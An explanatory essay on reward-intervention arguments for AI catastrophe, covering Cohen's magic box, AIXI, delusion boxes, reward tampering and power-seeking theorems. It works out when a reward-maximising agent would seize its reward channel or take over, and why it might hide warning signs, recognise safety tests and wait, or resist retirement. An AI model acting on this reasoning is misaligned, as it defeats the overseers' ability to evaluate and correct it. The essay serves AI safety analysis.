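# What reward-intervention arguments for AI catastrophe assume about human monitoring, recruited helpers and rival agents

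## Reward, planning agents and what the argument claims

Reward-intervention arguments concern artificial agents built to maximise a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. They conclude that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would seize control of the process that delivers the reward, and that its efforts to keep control would leave people without the means to live. The best-known version is in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). Much of this literature draws on the mathematical theory of ideal agents that Marcus Hutter founded. A large part of the case depends on what such an agent could get away with and who or what might stop it.

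### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent outputs actions and, after each one, receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. It uses its record of past actions, observations and rewards to learn how its actions affect later rewards, and it picks the actions that it predicts will bring the most reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares the agent to a dog that figures out which actions lead to a treat. Nobody can explain the trick to the dog, so it has to infer what the trainer wants from the treats.

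A chess program can have the rules of chess written into its code, but nobody has a program for the real world, as Cohen pointed out in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. An agent acting in the real world must therefore learn what its actions do. Its world-models are its hypotheses about how actions lead to observations and rewards.

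The quantity that the agent maximises is its expected total reward. In a simplified version of the notation in Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, it is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_m \mid h \,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at the present step, $m$ is the last step that counts, and $h$ is everything the agent has done and received so far. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible futures, weighted by the probability that the agent's world-model assigns to each. The agent chooses the course of action with the highest $V$.

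The stretch from $t$ to $m$ is the planning horizon, and its length can reverse the agent's choice. Take two plans, with rewards that run from 0 to 1. The steady plan brings 0.5 at every step. The slow plan brings nothing for ten steps and 1 at every step after that. An agent that counts ten steps values the steady plan at 5 and the slow one at 0, while an agent that counts a hundred values them at 50 and 90. Some designs have no fixed last step and instead give later rewards less and less weight, which has much the same effect. A myopic agent has a short horizon, but it can still learn from its entire past. Seizing something that people guard resembles the slow plan, since the effort and risk come early and the reward comes late.

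### The universal agent

To study what extreme competence would lead to, theorists often reason about a universal agent, an idealised planner that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. The standard example is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, describes it informally.

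AIXI begins with every world-model that a computer program could express. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each additional bit, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI drops programs that contradict its experience. For each course of action, it computes the weighted average of future reward across the remaining programs, and it chooses the course with the highest average. AIXI needs no separate curiosity drive because it runs a test whenever it expects to gain more reward from better later decisions than it would lose by testing. It stops testing when the remaining uncertainty no longer matters to its decisions.

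No computer can run AIXI. Genewein and colleagues liken the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself to build an engine, and say that a wide gap still separates it from working AI systems. A limitation more relevant to strategy is that none of the programs on AIXI's list contains AIXI or a similar agent, because AIXI is not computable. The original theory therefore cannot properly represent an agent that someone might damage or switch off, or a rival universal agent. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension that can represent both, but the classic results about reward predate it and don't use it.

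### The magic box

Cohen's central example starts with a hypothetical box that displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. Any real measure of human welfare is likely to be flawed, and he sets this familiar problem aside by stipulating that the box's measure is perfect. The trouble arises even with a perfect measure.

The agent runs on a computer, so to give it the number, someone points a camera at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. This chain of equipment is called the provision of reward. The designers hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number, and will improve the world by taking them.

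An agent of this type selects actions based on observations and rewards, and Cohen sees no clear way for a written goal like "make the world better" to enter that calculation. He says he has seen no convincing proposal, though he does not call it impossible. Chatbots do follow written instructions, but they learned to do so by imitating human text and through ratings of their answers, and those ratings reach the system through physical equipment, just as the box's number does.

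The agent's experience can fit several models of what determines its reward. Suppose the box showed 0.58 on Monday and 0.61 on Tuesday, and the camera recorded the same numbers. On the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, and so depends on the state of the world that the designers care about. On the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera records. Both models fit Monday and Tuesday, and both will fit every other day on which nothing comes between the box and the camera. So will a model that ties reward to the number passing down a particular wire. Cohen takes the names from the philosophical problem of distal content, which is the problem of explaining why a perception counts as being about a distant object and not about the light that reaches the eye.

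The agent can test the two models with a sheet of paper. If it gets a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.61, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.61 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward depends on what the camera sees. The distal model has failed, and no test of this kind can favour it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne make the general point by distinguishing a message from what it refers to. People send a reward to convey that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that.

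One of Cohen's interviewers suggested training this out of the agent by holding up sheets of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the correction needs its own signal, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which again fits all the data. Repeating such corrections often enough might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never gives it significant weight. Cohen thinks this is worth investigating but offers no evidence that it works.

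### What the agent does with its reward

An agent that has settled on the proximal model maximizes $V$ by making the camera see a 1 at every step that counts. This is called reward intervention because the agent intervenes in the provision of its reward, which then no longer tracks what the designers wanted. In the Oxford version, the agent gets reward when the camera sees a smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. The Oxford account compares the result to heroin addiction, except that the agent's ability to plan stays intact.

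The photograph would be enough for a single afternoon, but over a long horizon somebody might take it down or switch the computer off. If the agent can manage it, the best way to rule this out is takeover, meaning enough lasting control that people can no longer stop the agent or change its reward. Some risk remains even then. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* mentions asteroids and cosmic rays alongside meddling humans. More energy can always reduce such risks a little further, and the formula for $V$ includes no penalty for using it. If shielding that needs another power station cuts the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent builds it. Designers could subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward, but the penalty would arrive through the channel that the agent now controls.

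The conclusion is that the agent, without malice, uses all the energy it can get to secure its reward and leaves none for people, who need some to grow food. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy podcast that human extinction would be a likely side effect.

### Where the argument comes from

The basic suspicion predates the article. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* formalised the idea in 2011. It gave several variants of AIXI access to a "delusion box", a device between agent and world that lets the agent rewrite its own input. The reward-maximising variant programs the device to report a constant reward of 1, at the latest once the probability it assigns to the device existing passes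 $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without the device. For an expected reward of 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code, and argued that the optimal reward-maximiser now behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. They showed this for a special case, in which the code can be replaced only by a simpleton program that always does the same thing, and they called their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. The agent has ready access to the delusion box, and by assumption nothing else in the environment can read what the agent programs into it. No overseer, meaning a person or AI system that watches the agent and can report or stop it, has any chance to object.

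The idea of a struggle over resources comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A reading-group summary of its eighth chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, describes an AI whose goal is to make only ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always use more resources to become more certain that there are ten. The agent that guards its camera against comets reasons the same way. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues, citing Bostrom, called reward hijacking the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser. They designed a boxed agent, whose rewards stop before it can affect the outside world.

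The 2022 article added an explanation of why an agent would come to believe the proximal model. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 policy paper in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues extended the concern to long-term planning agents in general and proposed barring developers from building sufficiently capable ones.

### Which agents the claim covers

The claim covers highly capable agents that maximise reward over a long horizon. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently myopic agent should not behave this way. He also excludes imitation learners, which are trained to act as a person would, because they do not choose actions to maximise reward. He doubts that a weaker version of the argument holds for moderately capable agents. An agent that visibly misbehaves without taking over gets switched off, so misbehaving is a poor way to collect reward for an agent that cannot take over.

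Current chatbots are hard to classify. Around the time of the *Science* paper, Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose capabilities came from imitating human text. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning in training. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still considered it an open question how far such training teaches a model to plan implicitly.

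The argument also does not predict that anyone will build an agent of the dangerous kind. Cohen says that it makes no real statement about which agents people are likely to make. The uncertainty about the future is in the argument's assumptions, so anyone who doubts the outcome has to say which assumption will fail. Press coverage tended to leave out the assumptions. Slashdot's headline, *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, has no condition, but the remark by Cohen quoted in the story, that catastrophe is "not just possible, but likely", begins with one. Cohen also believes that the outcome is likely in practice, but that is his own forecast, and the argument can be sound without it.

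Cohen lists six assumptions. Some concern what the agent comes to believe about its reward. The strategic side of the case, which decides whether an agent with a motive for takeover could carry it out, comes down to four premises:

- The agent plans better than the people who would try to stop it.
- Its experiments on the provision of reward cost it little and go unnoticed.
- It can recruit helpers, people or programs that advance its plan, knowingly or not.
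- No rival, meaning another agent capable enough to change whether the plan succeeds, holds it in check.

Cohen lists superior planning and experiments with little downside among his assumptions. He does not list secrecy, although his remark about switching off misbehaving agents implies that it matters a good deal. He discusses helpers and rivals in interviews, where he argues that other advanced agents would gain more from joining a takeover than from preventing it.

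## The argument step by step, and where the premises enter

Cohen uses the first four of his six assumptions to argue that the agent would come to believe the proximal model, in which reward depends on the signal that physically reaches the agent. He uses the last two to argue that this belief would lead to a takeover. He went through all six on Hear This Idea and later gave the Center for AI Policy a shorter version. He does not present them as certain. For several, he describes an agent that would violate the assumption, and he thinks designing such agents is the most promising way to find new ideas in AI safety.

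### How the agent settles on the proximal model

The first assumption is that the agent comes up with hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen supports it with an imagined agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, the agent has to spend the first few rounds of each game guessing and testing what earns reward, then use the rest to collect it. Experience helps, since a shiny yellow disc is probably a coin in most games, but some games will still need testing. Cohen thinks much economically valuable work is like this, because the worker has to find out on the job what counts as success. Developers could produce this skill without programming it explicitly, by repeatedly altering a program and keeping the versions that earn the most reward.

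The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. In Cohen's examples, a test is a waste of time if one hypothesis seems a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards count. The agent should run the test if the two hypotheses are comparably plausible, the test would sacrifice little reward, and the agent will be acting for a long time.

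A small calculation shows how these quantities trade off. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal model, $g$ the extra reward per step that it could collect by acting on that model if the model is true, $n$ the number of steps left, and $c$ the reward it gives up by testing. Testing pays when

$$q \cdot g \cdot n > c$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $g$ cannot exceed 1, so in Cohen's first case the test is worth at most five billionths of the maximum reward for one step. Suppose instead that the agent considers the distal model nine times as likely as the proximal model, giving the proximal model a probability of only 0.1, but expects to gain 0.1 per step over a million steps if the proximal model is correct. The test is then worth 10,000, while holding up a sheet of paper for one step sacrifices at most 1 in reward, so the agent has excellent reason to run the test.

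Cohen expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan this way. He still lists it as an assumption because he has designed an agent that doesn't. This pessimistic agent, which he describes elsewhere in the interview, judges each plan by the worst case among the world-models that still fit its experience reasonably well. For a plan that nobody has tried, at least one of those models will predict a bad result. The agent therefore avoids novelty, and would have little reason to put a sheet of paper in front of its camera. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place.

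The third assumption is that the agent does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. Whether this holds depends on the agent's surroundings. Cohen's counterexample is a program that plays chess. On the distal model, the program gets reward when it wins. On the proximal model, it gets reward when a computer on some planet, simulating a chess game, records a win. The proximal model is so much more complicated that a rational agent would never use a move to test it. It is also hard to see how the program could test it, other than by using its pawn moves to send the spectators a message.

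The universal agent halves a program's starting weight for each additional bit, which gives rough numbers for this. If the proximal model takes thirty bits more than the distal one, it starts with about a billionth of the distal model's weight, and if it takes three bits more, it starts with an eighth. An agent that must understand cameras, computers and cables for its job already has most of the proximal model, so it needs few extra bits. The Conversation has a plainer version of the condition, that the agent lacks strong innate convictions about seemingly minor details of the world.

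Cohen finds the same pair of models in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent receives no reward and instead infers people's goals from their behaviour. The agent might conclude that people act to bring about good results. Or it might notice that their actions reliably cause recordings of human behaviour to enter its machine, and conclude that this is their goal. Cohen thinks an agent may be somewhat more likely to dismiss this second, proximal model here, but he regards the problem as essentially the same.

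The fourth assumption is that an agent gives up little by experimenting. Cohen considers this very likely to hold because a brilliant agent can usually think of a test that requires little sacrifice. For the Center for AI Policy, he assumed only that the sacrifice should not be extremely large. This weaker version is enough over a long horizon, because a large $n$ outweighs a considerable $c$. Over a short horizon, both versions may fail. Cohen explains that a myopic agent should behave differently because, if it counts only five steps, using one for a test takes up a fifth of everything it cares about.

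The calculation also shows that one assumption depends on another. The agent can collect the gain $g$ only by acting on the proximal model. If people would switch the agent off as soon as it did so, it would gain nothing from learning that the model is true, however little it gave up to find out. The case for experimenting therefore assumes that the agent has some chance of getting away with reward intervention later.

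Given all four assumptions, the agent runs the test, sees the distal model fail, and adopts something like the proximal model.

### From the proximal model to takeover

Cohen's interviewers asked why an agent clever enough to take over the world would not do something easier, such as rewriting the memory cell that holds its reward. He replied that it might well do that, but would also have to take over the world. Even if the agent thinks that reward is whatever the memory cell contains, it can foresee that people will notice the hack and shut it down the next day, so the hack alone would bring only one day of perfect reward.

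They also asked how much the argument depends on the proximal model, since any agent that fears interruption has a reason to seek power. Cohen agreed that an agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power, to make sure that things go well. In the magic-box example, this would be harmless by stipulation. With a more realistic reward, such as a person typing in how satisfied they are, an agent convinced of the distal model would hold back, since that person might be very dissatisfied with a takeover. An agent convinced of the proximal model would care only about what reaches the machine, so the person's displeasure would matter only if it could still affect the number.

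The fifth assumption is that takeover is possible if the agent has a rich enough set of actions. This combines the claim that some sequence of the available actions would lead to control with the claim that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find that sequence.

Cohen's boxed agent is meant to break the first of these. It works in a sealed room with the person who rewards it, and it can act only by displaying text on that person's screen. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent's objective includes no reward from after that point. Engineers would check that the machine's electrical activity can't be detected from outside, and an alarm would end the episode early if information seemed to be leaking out. The agent could still flatter or manipulate the person in the room to get more reward, but it would gain nothing by planting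 a plan for them to carry out afterwards.

The sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal one in any winnable contest. Cohen calls this pretty clear, and the contest he has in mind is over energy. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he told MPs that artificial systems could become as good at outfoxing people in geopolitics as they already are in games, and that nobody would want their life to depend on beating an AI at chess.

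His co-author Michael Osborne gave evidence at the same hearing and warned against reading too much into games. A game has explicit rules, a complete record of past play and usually a board that both sides can see in full. Real decisions lack these. Osborne was describing the AI of early 2023, and he also told the MPs that he found the bleak scenario realistic. His warning still weakens chess as evidence for the sixth assumption, because a contest for control of the world's energy would be very unlike chess.

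Cohen also gives a shorter version of the argument in two steps: advanced reinforcement learners will be extremely good at maximising reward, and truly maximising reward requires eliminating threats to it. He admits that this version is not quite careful enough. It skips how the agent identifies its reward and assumes that the agent can eliminate the threats.

### Which strategic premises Cohen states

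The table sets the four strategic premises against Cohen's numbered assumptions, with cheapness and secrecy on separate lines.

| Strategic premise | Where it enters the argument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent outplans people | Assumption 6, and to a lesser extent assumption 1 | Stated |
| Experiments are cheap | Assumption 4 | Stated |
| Experiments go unnoticed | Cohen's remarks about people switching the agent off | Implicit |
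| The agent can recruit helpers | The "rich enough" set of actions in assumption 5 | Implicit |
| No rival holds the agent in check | Assumption 6, where the opponent is humanity | Implicit |

The assumption that the agent's experiments go unnoticed is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the assumption that they are cheap. A sheet of paper costs almost nothing, but an agent seen holding one in front of its own camera may lose all its future reward. Cohen's remark about switching off misbehaving agents covers this case, but he adds that whatever happens before there are recognisable effects is not very relevant strategically. That is true if the early experiments leave no recognisable trace. The section on experiments discusses how the risk of detection changes the agent's calculation.

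The argument needs helpers because most AI systems can only put words on a screen or send commands to a computer, and this gives them a rich set of actions only if people and programs respond. When Cohen imagines two powerful AI systems in conflict, he supposes that they act on the world mainly by showing people text and getting them to do things. He rejects the traditional idea of confining an AI in a box because the AI can still talk to the person outside, which he considers a massive hole. When an MP asked him why people could not simply pull the plug, he said that a devious AI might first get onto the internet and have its code copied to a machine that nobody knows about. That plan needs a machine that will accept and run the copy, and perhaps somebody to pay for it.

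The sixth assumption covers an advanced agent competing with a suboptimal one, so it does not settle a contest between two equally advanced agents. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter likewise assume that advanced agents would beat humans "in head-to-head competitions", and they mention neither helpers nor rival agents. Cohen has argued in interviews that other advanced agents would side with the takeover. That argument relies on the first four assumptions holding for those agents too.

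### When intervention pays

Cohen used an analogy to explain to MPs why capability changes behaviour. A dog in training performs tricks because it has no other way to get treats. If a trainer takes a bag of treats into the woods and tries to teach a bear the same way, the bear will probably take the bag. The animals behave differently because of what each could get away with, not because of how they were trained.

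An invented example makes the comparison exact. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step by complying, that is, by doing what people want. If it attempts a takeover and succeeds, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If people catch it, it earns 0 for ever. Let $p$ be the probability of success. Over a long horizon the attempt is worth $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0$ per step, so the agent goes ahead only if $p$ exceeds 0.9. In general, the condition is

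$$p > \frac{r_{\text{comply}} - r_{\text{caught}}}{r_{\text{success}} - r_{\text{caught}}}$$

The threshold is high because the agent has little to gain. Success would increase its reward by 0.1 per step, while failure would reduce it by 0.9. An agent that gets only 0.5 by complying would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure, so it goes ahead once $p$ exceeds 0.5. The threshold also depends on how people treat the agent.

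| Situation | Compliance | Success | Caught | Agent attempts takeover if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-rewarded agent | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Poorly rewarded agent | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| People retrain a caught agent, which then earns 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| People will retire the agent halfway through its horizon | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the agent earns 0.9 for half of its horizon and nothing afterwards, so it averages 0.45. Its planned retirement therefore halves the threshold, even though its daily rewards are high while it runs. An agent that expects people to switch it off has less to lose by resisting, which is the survival motive from Ring and Orseau's work.

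The formula leaves out the time a takeover takes. Suppose the attempt takes ten steps, during which the agent gets no reward. With a horizon of 100 steps, a successful takeover and compliance both yield a total reward of 90, so the agent gains nothing from a takeover even if success is guaranteed. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the agent needs $p$ to exceed 900/990, or about 0.91. The threshold approaches 0.9 as the horizon grows.

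In all these cases, $p$ is the agent's own estimate. An overconfident agent will make attempts that fail, which would at least warn people. An agent that underestimates itself may comply when it could have succeeded.

The four strategic premises all affect $p$, which rises with better planning and willing helpers and falls with watchful overseers and capable rivals. Cohen's fifth and sixth assumptions amount to claiming that $p$ is close to 1 for a sufficiently advanced agent. If they are right, the exact threshold hardly matters, since any compliance reward noticeably below 1 gives the agent a reason to intervene. The threshold does matter for agents that plan well but are far from certain to succeed.

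### Why the agent may wait

An agent with a poor chance of success today can comply now and make its attempt later.

Suppose the agent that earns 0.9 per step by complying has a horizon of 10,000 steps. It puts its present chance of success at 0.6 and expects that chance to reach 0.95 after another 100 steps. Its expected reward is 6,000 if it makes its attempt immediately and 9,000 if it always complies. If it complies for 100 steps and then makes its attempt, it can expect 90 from the waiting period and $0.95 \times 9{,}900 = 9{,}405$ afterwards, or 9,495 in total, so waiting is the best of the three plans.

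Delaying the attempt remains the best plan if the present chance of success is 0.92. An immediate attempt would then be worth 9,200, which is more than permanent compliance but less than the 9,495 from delaying. Passing the threshold is therefore not enough to make the agent act. An agent that already receives high reward loses very little by waiting, and a small improvement in its odds makes up for the loss.

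The chance $p$ might rise as the agent learns more about the people and systems around it, and people who have come to rely on it may give it more access. Cohen told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that an agent much smarter than people would presumably avoid giving any warning signs while they could still shut it down. But $p$ can also fall. If the agent with a chance of 0.92 learns that better monitoring will soon reduce that chance permanently to 0.85, it does best to act at once. The same is true of an agent that expects a successor to replace it or another agent to seize control first.

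Good behaviour is hard to interpret because an agent that believes the distal model and an agent that is waiting for a chance to intervene may act identically for years. Cohen applies this to safety tests in which researchers trick an agent into thinking it has a real opportunity to escape and watch what it does. He expects such tests to work on agents that fall for the trick, perhaps for years and through hundreds of papers, and then to fail on the first agent that recognises a test, because that agent knows it must pass to be deployed. In the example, an agent that recognises a test knows that $p$ is close to zero, so it complies. The reasoning is sound for an agent of that kind, but it also means that a clean record is weak evidence either way, which makes Cohen's prediction hard to check in advance.

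### What other formal results assume

Two other well-known pieces of theory reach related conclusions, and neither settles how large $p$ is.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study the motive for reward intervention, or "reward tampering" as they call it. Hutter also co-wrote the 2022 article. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decisions and rewards. They say an agent has an instrumental goal for an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. The agent can have that goal only if a path of arrows leads from a decision through the event to a reward, though such a path doesn't guarantee that it does. For a standard reinforcement learner, such paths run through the program that computes the reward and through the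 information that program receives. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with either.

The ability to tamper is thus part of the definition. Everitt and colleagues do not assume that any particular agent has this ability, and they decline to say how much capability tampering would take. In 2021 they judged that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering.

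Their main example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

The designers want $\theta_{\text{diamond}} = 1$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}} = -1$, so that only diamonds earn reward. But the initial settings wrongly favour rocks. Stepping on a square called the user corrects them, and the agent can also flip each setting itself by stepping on another square. The best plan for a standard reinforcement learner is to make both settings 1 and push everything into the goal area. A rock and a diamond together then earn 2 per step, where the designers would have given 0. In a second version, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, and it gets the most reward by filling its entire view with them and going to the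 goal area.

The user in this world is a square that cannot object, call for help or switch anything off, and the agent can walk around it. In the terms of the takeover example, $p$ is 1 and nobody catches the agent. The grid shows that the agent has a motive to tamper when tampering carries no risk. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state, an exception that also follows from the inequality.

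Everitt and colleagues focus mostly on removing the agent's motive to tamper with its reward. In one design, the agent evaluates future events with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by installing a more generous one for later. One version of this design also gives the agent no reason to resist corrections. They propose basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world to counter faked observations, which requires a reward function that can interpret those beliefs correctly. If such designs worked in practice, the agent would leave its reward alone at any value of $p$. They have less faith in isolating or encrypting the reward process, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. This view is close to Cohen's last two assumptions, and like him they offer it as a judgement without deriving it.

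Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove theorems about agents that behave perfectly for whatever reward they have. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it for a state $s$ by

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[\,V^*_R(s) - R(s)\,\right]$$

$R$ is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting from $s$ could expect to collect, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward of the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front converts the total to a per-step figure. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has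 a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can go to either of two other states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

The proof uses a symmetry between reward functions. Suppose that going right offers everything that going left does and something more. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards on the left with those of their counterparts on the right produces a reward function that makes right the better choice. At least as many reward functions therefore favour right as favour left, and more do if the extra options are worth having. An agent cannot leave shutdown, so shutting down usually offers fewer options than staying on. If an agent can settle in any of ten states, including shutdown, and the rewards are random, shutdown is the best place to settle only one time in ten. The theorem about shutdown applies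 to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.

This supports the motive for takeover without relying on the proximal model. It fits Cohen's admission that an agent convinced of the distal model might seek power too. But the theorems concern how often a behaviour is optimal across rearrangements of the rewards, and designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that even careful designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that avoids the problem.

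In the mathematics, overseers, helpers and rivals are all part of the environment. For each state and action, the environment has fixed probabilities for what happens next, and the optimal policy takes full account of them. A guard who locks the door when the agent approaches is therefore equivalent to an automatic lock. The guard can react, but only by a fixed rule, and cannot choose a strategy in response to the agent's. So when Turner and colleagues write that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", that condition includes all of Cohen's fifth assumption. They say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

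They also show why it matters that real agents are not optimal. In one of their examples, an agent can choose from an astronomical number of actions, and only two lead to places it could not otherwise reach. A perfect planner has the power to reach those places, but a real agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two actions, just as the existence of a winning lottery ticket gives a person no real power to win. Cohen's fifth assumption has the same gap between a takeover plan existing and the agent being able to find it, and he fills it by stipulating that the agent is sufficiently advanced.

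### Whether trained agents aim at reward

These steps assume an agent that tries to get reward, and a popular objection denies that training produces one. One of Cohen's interviewers raised it, citing Alex Turner's post *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. According to the objection, developers use reward to select and adjust agents, which need never know that it exists, just as a breeder can produce dogs that do a trick well by selecting the best performers in each litter, without the dogs ever knowing about treats. Cohen replied on Hear This Idea that an agent in a series of new games has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that the agent can interfere with that observation, whatever one calls it. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to. He accepts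 that an agent might simply want to win at chess, but describes this as an enormous bias towards one account of its reward, which is a case where his third assumption fails. The interviewer then pointed out that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet they mostly care about other things. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and learns only from lives that people have lived, while a training algorithm can also test an agent on imagined situations, such as a world with sperm banks. His reply is persuasive for agents that must keep working out their goals. It is weaker for agents that learn their habits in training and receive no reward in use, though Cohen expects these to be of limited use in some settings. The experiments on trained models bear on which kind of agent present methods produce.

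## If the agent cannot outplan people

The premise that the agent outplans people combines three claims: a winning plan exists among the actions open to the agent, the agent finds it, and people fail to counter it. Cohen's fifth assumption covers the first two and his sixth covers the third. An observer who gives each claim a probability of 0.9, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the probability of a successful takeover at 0.73. In the earlier example, a well-rewarded agent would not attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeded 0.9.

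Two board games that Ismail (2022) mentions in *Political economy of superhuman AI* help to separate the claims. In checkers, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so even the most advanced planner cannot beat a perfect opponent. In Hex, two players place pieces to try to connect opposite sides of a board, and one of them always succeeds. The first player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first could place a piece anywhere and then follow that strategy as though moving second, since an extra piece is never a disadvantage. This proof doesn't show what the winning strategy is, so a player can know that a winning plan exists without being able to find it.

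The reason people are safe depends on which claim fails. If no winning plan exists, the agent's ability doesn't matter, and people stay safe until somebody gives the agent more access. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely partly on this point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. If a plan exists but the agent can't find it, people are safe only until a better planner appears or the agent gets more time to search. If people can counter the plan, their safety depends on the gap in ability between them and the agent, which can widen even while people improve.

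One of Cohen's interviewers on Hear This Idea remarked that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed. But those groups planned about as well as their opponents, so we can learn little from their failure about what a much better planner would find.

### Long-range planning in a noisy world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) doubt that superior intelligence helps much with strategies that unfold over years and involve many other agents, though they expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of scientific discovery. Small uncertainties grow in such long-range plans, as they do in weather forecasts. A sophisticated model forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb does, but its advantage shrinks and eventually disappears as the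 forecast reaches further ahead. Barak and Edelman expect that, beyond some horizon, a brilliant planner likewise does no better than a competent one.

Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Those chief executives still earned roughly three times as much as the doctors. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. This is weak evidence about AI because it compares people within a fairly narrow range of ability, and because voters and company boards choose leaders for many reasons besides ability.

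The argument from noise is stronger when applied to the takeover threshold. If a plan has twenty steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with a probability of 0.97, the whole plan succeeds with a probability of only 0.54. To reach 0.9, the agent would need about 0.995 at every step. If chance events regularly upset good plans, they could therefore deter a well-rewarded agent even if it planned better than anyone else. They would not deter the poorly rewarded agent in the earlier example, which needed only 0.5. An agent could also improve its odds with backup plans, provided that a failed step did not alert anyone.

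Barak and Edelman add that long-range planning is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step carries a 1% risk of reaching a dead end, an agent rewarded only after a thousand steps will avoid every dead end about four times in 100,000, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, but an agent in the real world can't. They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems mostly on short tasks, and saw no reason for such training to produce long-term goals. Their argument is about which agents people will build, not what a long-term planner could do once it existed.

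One commenter on the essay points out that an AI needs only one strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. Another questions their division of labour, in which engineers and scientists have short-term goals and leaders have long-term ones. Richard Hamilton, for example, had a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

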